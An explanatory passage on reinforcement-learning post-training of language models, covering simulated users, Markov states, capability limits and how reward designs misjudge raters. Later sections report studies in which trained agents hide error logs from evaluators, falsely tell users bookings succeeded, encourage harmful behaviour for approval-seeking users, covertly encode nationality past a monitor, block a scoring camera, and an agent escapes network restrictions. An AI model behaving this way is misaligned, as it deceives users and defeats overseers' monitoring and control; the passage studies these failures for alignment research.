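The comparisons in the table involve games and web searches, which software can repeat thousands of times. Conversations need someone to reply, and training takes more conversations than people could reasonably provide. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the user. Its instructions describe a goal and some private facts, such as a booking number or which file to delete. Simulated users also appear in tests, including the airline tasks that Oh and colleagues used.

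When the user is simulated, developers can see the hidden part of the state. They can check whether the assistant met the user's goal, and they can restart a conversation from any point, as REFUEL and other branching methods require. With a real person, developers may have only a rating, a complaint or silence to judge success by.

But the simulation also determines what the assistant learns. Suppose an assistant finds the right file 80% of the time by guessing and 95% of the time by asking the user first. If the simulated user always answers, training favours asking. If one in five real users leaves when asked, asking succeeds only 76% of the time, and guessing is the better policy by this measure. A correct training algorithm can therefore produce the wrong behaviour when the simulation's transition probabilities are wrong.

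Simulated users are probably too easy in other ways. A model that follows written instructions tends to state its goal clearly, remember what it said and stay polite. Real users change their minds, misread questions, give wrong information and sometimes don't know what they want. A simulator may also accept a confident false claim that a person with relevant knowledge would challenge, and the model being trained will learn to exploit such weaknesses, just as it learns to exploit errors in a reward model.

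Varying the simulated users' patience, knowledge and honesty would make training more robust, but the developers still have to decide how common each kind of user is. Comparing simulated conversations with real ones can expose some errors, such as simulated users who never end the conversation. But training may produce behaviour that no deployed assistant has shown, and the comparison is less useful for checking how simulated users reply to it.

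## What counts as the state

In a conversation, the history can leave out facts that matter, such as which file the user means. In other tasks, it contains far more than the model needs. When a model works through a puzzle alone, for example, the starting position and the full list of moves are a valid Markov state because they include everything that affects the future. But two different lists of moves count as different states even if they lead to the same position.

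Suppose a Sudoku grid has ten empty cells and a model always fills in the right digit. It can reach 1,024 different boards, counting unfinished ones, through about 9.9 million different sequences of moves. Filling the top row before the bottom row leads to the same board as the reverse order, with the same best next moves. A learner that treats each sequence as a separate state has to learn that such sequences are equivalent.

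A more compact state is a function of the history, one that gives sequences like these the same value. It has the Markov property if any two histories with the same value have the same probabilities of later rewards and states, whatever the model does next.

### The combination lock and three puzzles

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that the lack of compact states limits what post-training can teach. Their simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Yuan and Xie trained two small neural networks to estimate action values. One received the current position and learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the other received the list of previous actions and had not opened the lock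 after 800,000.

The two inputs differ in feedback as well as size. An agent that sees it is back at the start knows that its last action was wrong. An agent that sees only a list of its actions can't tell this unless it already knows the combination, and the reward doesn't help because it is the same for every move before the last. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra feedback.

The main experiments used two language models and three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs between some cells). Each model had brief supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO training with a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average success rate (%) over 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles.

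| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and moves | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves so far | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

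(A fuller set of results in the same paper gives 93.5, 2.3 and 0.1 for the first row.) On puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B solved 31.6% of Sokoban and 42.6% of Futoshiki when given the current board, and none of either when given the list of moves.

### The state or the transition model?

For the models given the current board, the puzzle software worked out that board during training. At test time, a separate 3-billion-parameter model did so, after training on between 91,000 and 174,000 examples of moves and their results. The models given only the moves had no such help, and they had to choose each move without writing any reasoning. Yuan and Xie switched reasoning off because models otherwise predict later boards in their reasoning, which would have made the comparison less clear. The experiments therefore don't show how well a model given only the moves performs when it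 can write down the board itself.

The rows with all boards and moves help separate the effect of giving the model the state from the effect of discarding the history. For Qwen3-4B, adding the boards to the history accounts for about three quarters of the total gain on Sokoban and three fifths on Futoshiki. Removing the old boards and moves accounts for the rest.

Sokoban and Futoshiki also seem to be hard for different reasons. A Futoshiki board is just the starting grid plus the entries so far, whereas the model has to work out a Sokoban board move by move. After training on a larger set of worked examples, with no RL, Qwen3-4B solved 57.9% of Futoshiki puzzles from the list of moves and 62.5% from the current board. On Sokoban the figures were 2.2% and 56.2%. The list of moves was therefore an adequate input for Futoshiki, and RL had failed to find a good policy that used it.

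Better credit assignment shrank the same gap from 75 points to 10. Yuan and Xie replaced GRPO's single score with the exact advantage of each move under the best policy, and skipped the supervised stage. Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles when given the list of moves and 64.8% when given the current board.

### What the sample-complexity result assumes

Yuan and Xie also bound how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the optimal one over H steps:

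$$J(\pi^*) - \max_t J(\pi_t) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\,C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_P$$

$$C = \sqrt{\max_{t,h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{*}}{d_h^{t}}\right)^2\right]}$$

Here ε_opt is the average optimisation error per step and ε_stat is the root-mean-square error of the advantage estimates. For any state and action, the transition model predicts the wrong next state with probability at most ε_P. The last term disappears for a learner that uses only the history. The proof also assumes deterministic transitions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

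C measures how well the training policy covers what the optimal policy does. For a compact-state learner, d is the probability of being in a given state at step h and taking a given action. For a history learner, d is the probability of the whole sequence of actions. If the optimal policy fills the Sudoku's ten empty cells in a fixed order and the training policy enters correct digits in random order, C is about 1,900 for histories and 35 for boards.

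Merging histories doesn't always help this much. Having a small number of states makes good coverage possible, but the policy still has to reach them. In the combination lock, only one sequence of actions leads from the start to the last position in the minimum number of moves. If the current policy acts at random for ten moves, C is 32 with either kind of state, even though Yuan and Xie use the lock to illustrate the benefit of merging.

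These are upper limits on the error, so a worse limit for histories doesn't prove that learning from them needs more samples. A neural network can learn to treat different histories alike. The guarantee also requires a very accurate transition model. With 100 steps and one error in a thousand predictions, the last term is 2,000, although the total reward can't exceed 100.

### Does post-training add abilities?

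The "capability ceiling" in the paper's title refers to a dispute over whether RL teaches a language model anything new or only makes existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The trained model does better with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only the first.

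They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another base model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that its trained version solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers checked the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely answered correctly, and among its correct answers they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each had.

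*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations and concludes that training changes the models' final outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors.

Two papers report counterexamples. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved no mazes with two or more turns before RL, even with 512 attempts, but solved about 10% of two-turn mazes afterward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used staged training to reach a 100% success rate on one family of programming-like puzzles. Yuan and Xie object that such successes depend on warm-up phases, partial rewards or carefully chosen difficulty. They describe the method fairly, but the models still learned the tasks.

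Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model can in principle write any response, and a solution is absent only if it is too unlikely to ever be sampled. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new abilities by making the model better at the sub-tasks that make them up. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. In practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before, though one could also describe the change as making existing steps more likely.

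*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can both shrink and expand the range of problems a model can solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the outcome seems to depend on how close the base model is to solving the task. This fits the evidence better than a fixed limit on what the model can learn to solve.

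The Markov-state experiments don't settle the question either. With the current board as input, RL raised Qwen3-4B's pass@128 on Futoshiki from 11% to 85%. With the list of moves as input, pass@128 rose only from 5% to 7%. The gain with the board is a real expansion over the model that entered RL. But Yuan and Xie explain that the original Qwen3-4B was trained to solve such puzzles from start to finish by reasoning, and that they had switched reasoning off. So the trained policy may have learned to play in a new format without gaining an ability that the original model lacked.

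### The coverage lower bound

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the optimal policy under the KL penalty raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

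This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a good one. In the two-token example with β = 1, the number is 1.7. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts and β is 0.05, the number is about a million.

The theorem concerns policies that reweight the reference model using d numerical features of each response. Rewards differ by at most 1, and the algorithm learns about responses only by sampling them. If it works on every such problem with coverage up to C, then it must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

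$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}$$

The proof hides one good response among many. The algorithm can search blindly for parameters that make this response likely, which takes exponentially many samples in d, or it can sample from the reference model until the response appears. The middle term arises because the penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient C_cov is at most e^(1/β). Because this exponential is a bound on C_cov, it doesn't represent a separate way to find the response, although Yuan and Xie describe it as what brute-force exploration requires when coverage is poor.

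The bound applies to computation but not to feedback. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of scored responses doesn't depend on coverage, though it still has to generate many more unscored ones. The bound is also a worst-case result, and most real problems have more clues to the answer than a problem with a single hidden response.

Foster and colleagues show that the number of samples needed can fall sharply even without a compact state. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the reference model gets each step right half the time. If the optimal policy is nearly always right, it makes the whole solution about a million times more likely, but each step only about twice as likely. The number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the smaller factor. The algorithm uses the full text as its state and relies on being able to restart from any partial response.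 The proof requires the optimal policy to have the same simple form at each token as the learner's policies, and Foster and colleagues regard the algorithm as a proof of concept.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a matching limit. An algorithm that has only final scores, with no value function, must do an amount of work that grows with the coverage of whole responses. The ceiling therefore seems to come at least as much from missing information about partial solutions as from using history as the state. The Futoshiki results also suggest this, since the history-based model could learn when it was given exact credit for each move.

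### Summarising and erasing the context

Software can rarely print the state of a real task as it can a game board, so developers often let the model write its own summary and discard older text, usually to keep long tasks within the model's context limit. Yuan and Xie describe one example, the Markovian Thinker of Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), which divides reasoning into chunks of fixed size and erases the earlier text between them. During RL, the policy learns to end each chunk with a note that lets it continue. WebResearcher, another 2025 system, trains a single model to write both the next state and the next action.

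A shorter context isn't automatically a Markov state. Suppose the assistant asked to delete "the old report" learns that the user means the March draft, then summarises the conversation as "the user wants the old report deleted". The summary merges this conversation with others in which the user meant a different file, so the assistant has to ask again or guess. Yuan and Xie point out that existing summarisation methods don't require merged histories to have the same future.

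RL can still reward good summaries indirectly. If the policy writes the summary, the summary's tokens are actions, and a missing detail lowers the chance of success later. Credit assignment is harder, though, because the failure may come many turns after the omission. The training software also has to compute the probabilities of later tokens from the shortened context, because the policy generated those tokens without the erased text.

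### Environments without a ready-made state

*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that web browsers, terminals and similar environments don't provide a suitable state. It lists four missing inputs: a set of states, a rule that turns observations into states, transitions that someone has checked, and a test for whether the task is finished. Which details belong in the state depends on the goal. Two browsing histories that differ only in the contents of a shopping basket can count as the same state for an agent that summarises a page, but not for one that has to pay. A state detailed enough for every goal would be close to the full history.

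The policy gradient is valid when the state is the full history, which can include the goal. They therefore go too far in concluding that value functions and policy gradients have no well-defined object to work on. Their argument better supports the claim that no single compact state will serve every task.

The proposed agent builds its own states. Before acting, it writes a condition that should hold afterwards, such as "the total distance is derived from that pace". It then acts and checks whether the condition holds. If it does, the condition becomes the new state. If the check keeps failing, the agent rewrites the rest of its plan. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget and other limits, the agent met 97.4% of the hard constraints, 14.8 percentage points more than an earlier system that used a larger model.

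Jeong and colleagues prove that these states have the Markov property, but they assume that the environment's response depends on the past only through the current condition and the remaining plan. A website that locks an account after three failed logins would break this assumption unless the agent had recorded the failures. The agent used prompting without RL, so the gain on TravelPlanner is evidence for planning with explicit conditions, but not yet for training on them.

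## What the framings assume about people and the world

A compact state can leave out facts about the task. Most framings also leave out the people who judge the responses, and treat the reward as a fixed function that only has to be measured. When the reward comes from human feedback, this assumes that raters want the same things, notice what matters, keep the same preferences throughout and can judge a response before its consequences are known. The framings also assume that the environment works as its designers expected.

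### One reward for all raters

Suppose a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though the students who need it may depend on hearing about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this example to introduce hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's income, the instructions the rater followed or a lapse of attention.

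If z is the hidden context and u(y, z) is the value of response y in that context, the comparisons reveal only an average over contexts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathbf{1}\{u(y_1,z) > u(y_2,z)\}\right]$$

Suppose that reading about the grant lowers value by 1 unit for each high-income student and raises it by 10 for each low-income student, and that 80% of the students have high incomes. Mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units of value on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, but the comparison results would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

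With unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a response to another one. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses K, M, N from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them M, N, K. The model ranks M first, with an average of 70% to K's 60%, even though most raters prefer K to M.

| Response | Against K | Against M | Against N | Average |
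|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| M | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| N | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

M gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer K. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks M last. But if the larger group falsely claimed to prefer N to M, M's average would fall to 40% and K would win with 60%.

If hidden context shifts the value of each response by independent random amounts from the same distribution, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Raters' ordinary carelessness may therefore matter less than systematic differences between groups.

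Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's dialogues, where raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. When the training data mixed the two without labels, the method detected the missing information as a drop in the share of variation that the response itself explained, to 0.53 from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

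The researchers then used prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% instead of 68.2%. The study didn't train a chatbot with these reward models. The cautious rule could also backfire in the admissions example, because raters disagree about information that a few users need badly and most slightly dislike.

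### What the evaluator can see

Even a single rater with stable preferences may not see everything the model did. An agent that installs software might run hundreds of commands, while the evaluator reads only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation O(τ) of the trajectory τ and forms a belief B about what happened. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns the return that the evaluator expects under this belief:

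$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

In their main example, an agent can redirect error messages so that the log doesn't record them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try, and so values an empty log at −1.

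| Agent's choice | True average return | Average return as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. To remove the incentive, the evaluator would have to be more than 80% sure, on seeing an empty log, that the agent had hidden a failure. An ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would make no error on average, but raters don't know the policy, which also changes during training.

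Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of result is general. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's trajectories, and E⁻ the average amount by which it underestimates them. A policy's judged return is then its true return plus E⁺ − E⁻. If RLHF's best policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. So its E⁺ is higher, which they call deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which they call overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. They define deception only in terms of the evaluator's errors, so it doesn't require intent.

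Overjustification is a less obvious problem, in which the agent leaves the evaluator better informed but sacrifices too much to make a good impression. For example, it might print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, because a short one could suggest that it had skipped the work.

One remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into reward learning, but this can still leave the reward ambiguous. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, developers can learn only the average value of the two cases from the comparisons. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In practice, developers would have to estimate the beliefs of real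 people, who don't form beliefs about the complete state of a computer.

### Preferences that the model can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed. Its dynamic-reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person, so the transition function is P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can judge the same action differently as θ changes.

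In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. Showing him the theories at all three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as they arrive will convert him. Other ways of choosing whose judgement counts give different answers.

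| Preferences that judge each step | Best policy when Bob starts out sceptical | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the time | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing his preferences |
| His initial preferences | Do nothing | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| His final preferences | Convert him, even in one step | Ignores any earlier objection |
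| All preferences he could come to have, each of which must accept the policy | Do nothing | Often rules out every useful action |

Adding θ to the state would turn this into an ordinary MDP only after someone had decided which version of Bob's preferences to use for evaluation. The rewards alone don't determine that choice, because they would be the same if the system were offering a hard course that Bob hated at first and later valued, which many people would welcome.

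Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They note that standard RLHF resembles using final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. By then, flattery or a confident tone may have affected them.

### Judging before or after the consequences

Advice often can't be judged properly until someone has followed it. A shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution may give the assistant a high rating, then find that it doesn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the value that the shopper expects at the time of rating the foresight value. It depends on beliefs that the assistant has just influenced:

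$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, b is their belief about the world, and U is the expected benefit of what they then do. The hindsight value replaces b with the prediction P_W of a separate world model that doesn't receive the assistant's message. The message still affects what the shopper buys, but a false claim about the television no longer makes the purchase look better.

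Liang and colleagues trained Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with either immediate or hindsight feedback. In their hindsight method, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A language model then reveals what the customer got, and the simulated customer chooses between two assistants' services only after seeing this. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the customer fell, and the assistant learned to claim features that products lacked.

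They then tested two of the trained models with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the buyer's requirement, 0 for not buying, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
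| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for standard RLHF, because people's immediate ratings hardly differed between the two assistants. The evidence is strong for this narrow task, where the assistant's answers were written in advance and a product either met the requirement or didn't. The feedback used in training was also simulated. The effects of a poor career decision may take years to become apparent, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss such long chains of events.

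Hindsight also leaves the problem of changing preferences untouched. Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back and approve of his conversion.

### When the environment differs from the design

Training optimises a policy for the transitions and rewards that the software produces, which may differ from those its designers had in mind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box enter. The designers thought of the camera as part of the scoring, but for the agent it is another object on the grid. The agent earns 1 for each box, so the best policy is to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

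The same can happen to the barriers around a training run. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past its network restrictions and reached an outside service.

A richer model would include the cameras, network filters and grading programs in the state, as things that actions can change. This helps designers address the weaknesses they think of, but not those they haven't noticed, so they still need to test the real system.

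### How the training horizon changes incentives

An action that changes a person or a camera often increases reward only later, so the incentive to take it depends on how far ahead training assigns credit. Training on whole conversations, unlike training on single responses, directly credits a message for making the user easier to please later. Crediting messages for their later effects can teach an assistant to ask useful questions, but it can also teach it to lower the user's expectations.

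Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon. It allows kinds of influence that take several steps, it leaves time for influence that reduces reward at first to increase it later, and it can include later losses that a short horizon leaves out. Suppose clickbait earns a reward of 3 today and reduces later rewards to 1 a day, while honest headlines earn 2 every day. Clickbait earns more over one day (3 versus 2) but less over five days (7 versus 10). Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives and creates others.

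A model can learn to influence users within a single response, without optimizing over a long horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from conversations of one or two turns. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets, since they couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the simulated user wanted approval.

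The therapy behaviour persisted when only 2% of users rewarded it. The assistant encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The conversation contained clues about the user, so the policy could maximise the reward separately for each kind of user, and good feedback from the other 98% gave little protection. In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, the majority's preferences override the minority's because the reward model can't tell the groups apart.

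Safeguards helped only partly. Adding general safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

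All of these users were simulated, and some of their reactions were deliberately extreme. The later shopping study adds evidence from real people, although for a milder harm. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, so their results don't show that longer horizons are worse in practice.

### Training one step at a time

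MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, tries to keep the useful part of a long horizon. It optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a)\right]$$

This is single-turn training with a score based on better information. For example, a question about which old report to delete gets credit because the overseer expects it to help, regardless of what happens in the rest of the episode.

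Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An agent trained with ordinary RL has an incentive to control them all. The first agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary RL on two tasks of two steps each, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same rewards for both methods. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained with ordinary RL got a higher training reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

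In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

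These experiments are good evidence that cutting credit between steps can stop such cooperation. But they are short and were built to contain a particular exploit. In the programming task, the researchers also first prompted the model to write bad code so that training had something to improve.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a frozen model make the loan decision, the hidden use of nationality returned. Estimating step values by sampling continuations works well for mathematics, but here it would undo much of the protection for the same reason.

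Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the case for hindsight feedback, arguing that foresight will be safer for systems more capable than people. The two methods address different failures. A shop assistant can mislead a customer in one message, and showing the outcome exposes this. Hindsight is less reliable when an agent can tamper with the outcome over several steps. The choice depends largely on whether the evaluator can trust the outcome more than the forecast.

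MONA reduces performance because the policy learns only plans whose value an overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. Ordinary RL could discover the move because the rules of Go define winning exactly, but an overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers.

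A model trained with a short horizon may still have long-range aims. The horizon describes how training assigns credit, and a policy can still produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Next-token prediction already teaches models to write coherent paragraphs, and pre-training text is full of people pursuing plans. An overseer may also approve of actions because they serve a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes RL's incentive for multi-step exploits, and warn that a model could still pursue them for other reasons.

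### Leaving the goal unknown

The methods so far produce a score and then maximise it. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where a^H and a^R are their actions. Only the person knows θ, which describes the goal. The assistant has to infer it from what the person does, and both try to maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

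Asking is useful here because the answer gives the assistant information about θ. With the three old reports, asking raises the chance of the right deletion from about 33% to 95%, so the assistant should ask unless the penalty for interrupting exceeds about 0.62 of the reward for a successful deletion. The assistant also gains nothing from a high rating for the wrong deletion, because its reward depends on the goal rather than the rating.

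If the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ. Such problems can be solved exactly only when they are small, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people act. Earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in a simplified Minecraft, where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

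PPO did badly. A block placed on an uncertain guess is often wrong, and part of the reward depends on the other player, so early in training PPO mostly learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose a move. The table shows average results over 1,000 test episodes with a simulated person and new houses.

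| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most extra help in training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

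This is real progress on the computational problem. Specifying what people want was much easier than usual, because a collection of finished houses supplied the training goals and every correct block earned one point. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that hidden test cases could play the same role in programming. Requests for advice rarely come with a comparable record of what the person wants. The game also keeps θ fixed, so it doesn't address preferences that change under the assistant's influence.

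### The case for simple framings

Simple framings remain attractive because a policy gradient needs only responses and scores. Each richer model also needs something that developers may not have, such as the rater's identity, the rater's beliefs about unseen events, or a realistic simulation of the user. Developers of a large chatbot with millions of users record almost none of this, and some of it would be intrusive to collect.

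A richer model of people can also do harm if it is wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a reward fits all the feedback and the evaluator's exact beliefs, yet leads to a worse policy than ignoring the fact that the evaluator sees only part of what happens. In an assistance game, an assistant with a poor model of people could misread a correction and confidently pursue the wrong goal. A single score at least makes it easy to see what training rewarded.

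Developers can often correct one assumption without replacing the whole framing. Distributional preference learning changes the reward model, and MONA changes the forecast and how far back rewards are credited to earlier actions. Liang and colleagues kept standard PPO and DPO and changed only what the simulated customer knew before giving feedback. These corrections are easiest when the missing information takes little effort to supply, as when a shopper can check what arrived.
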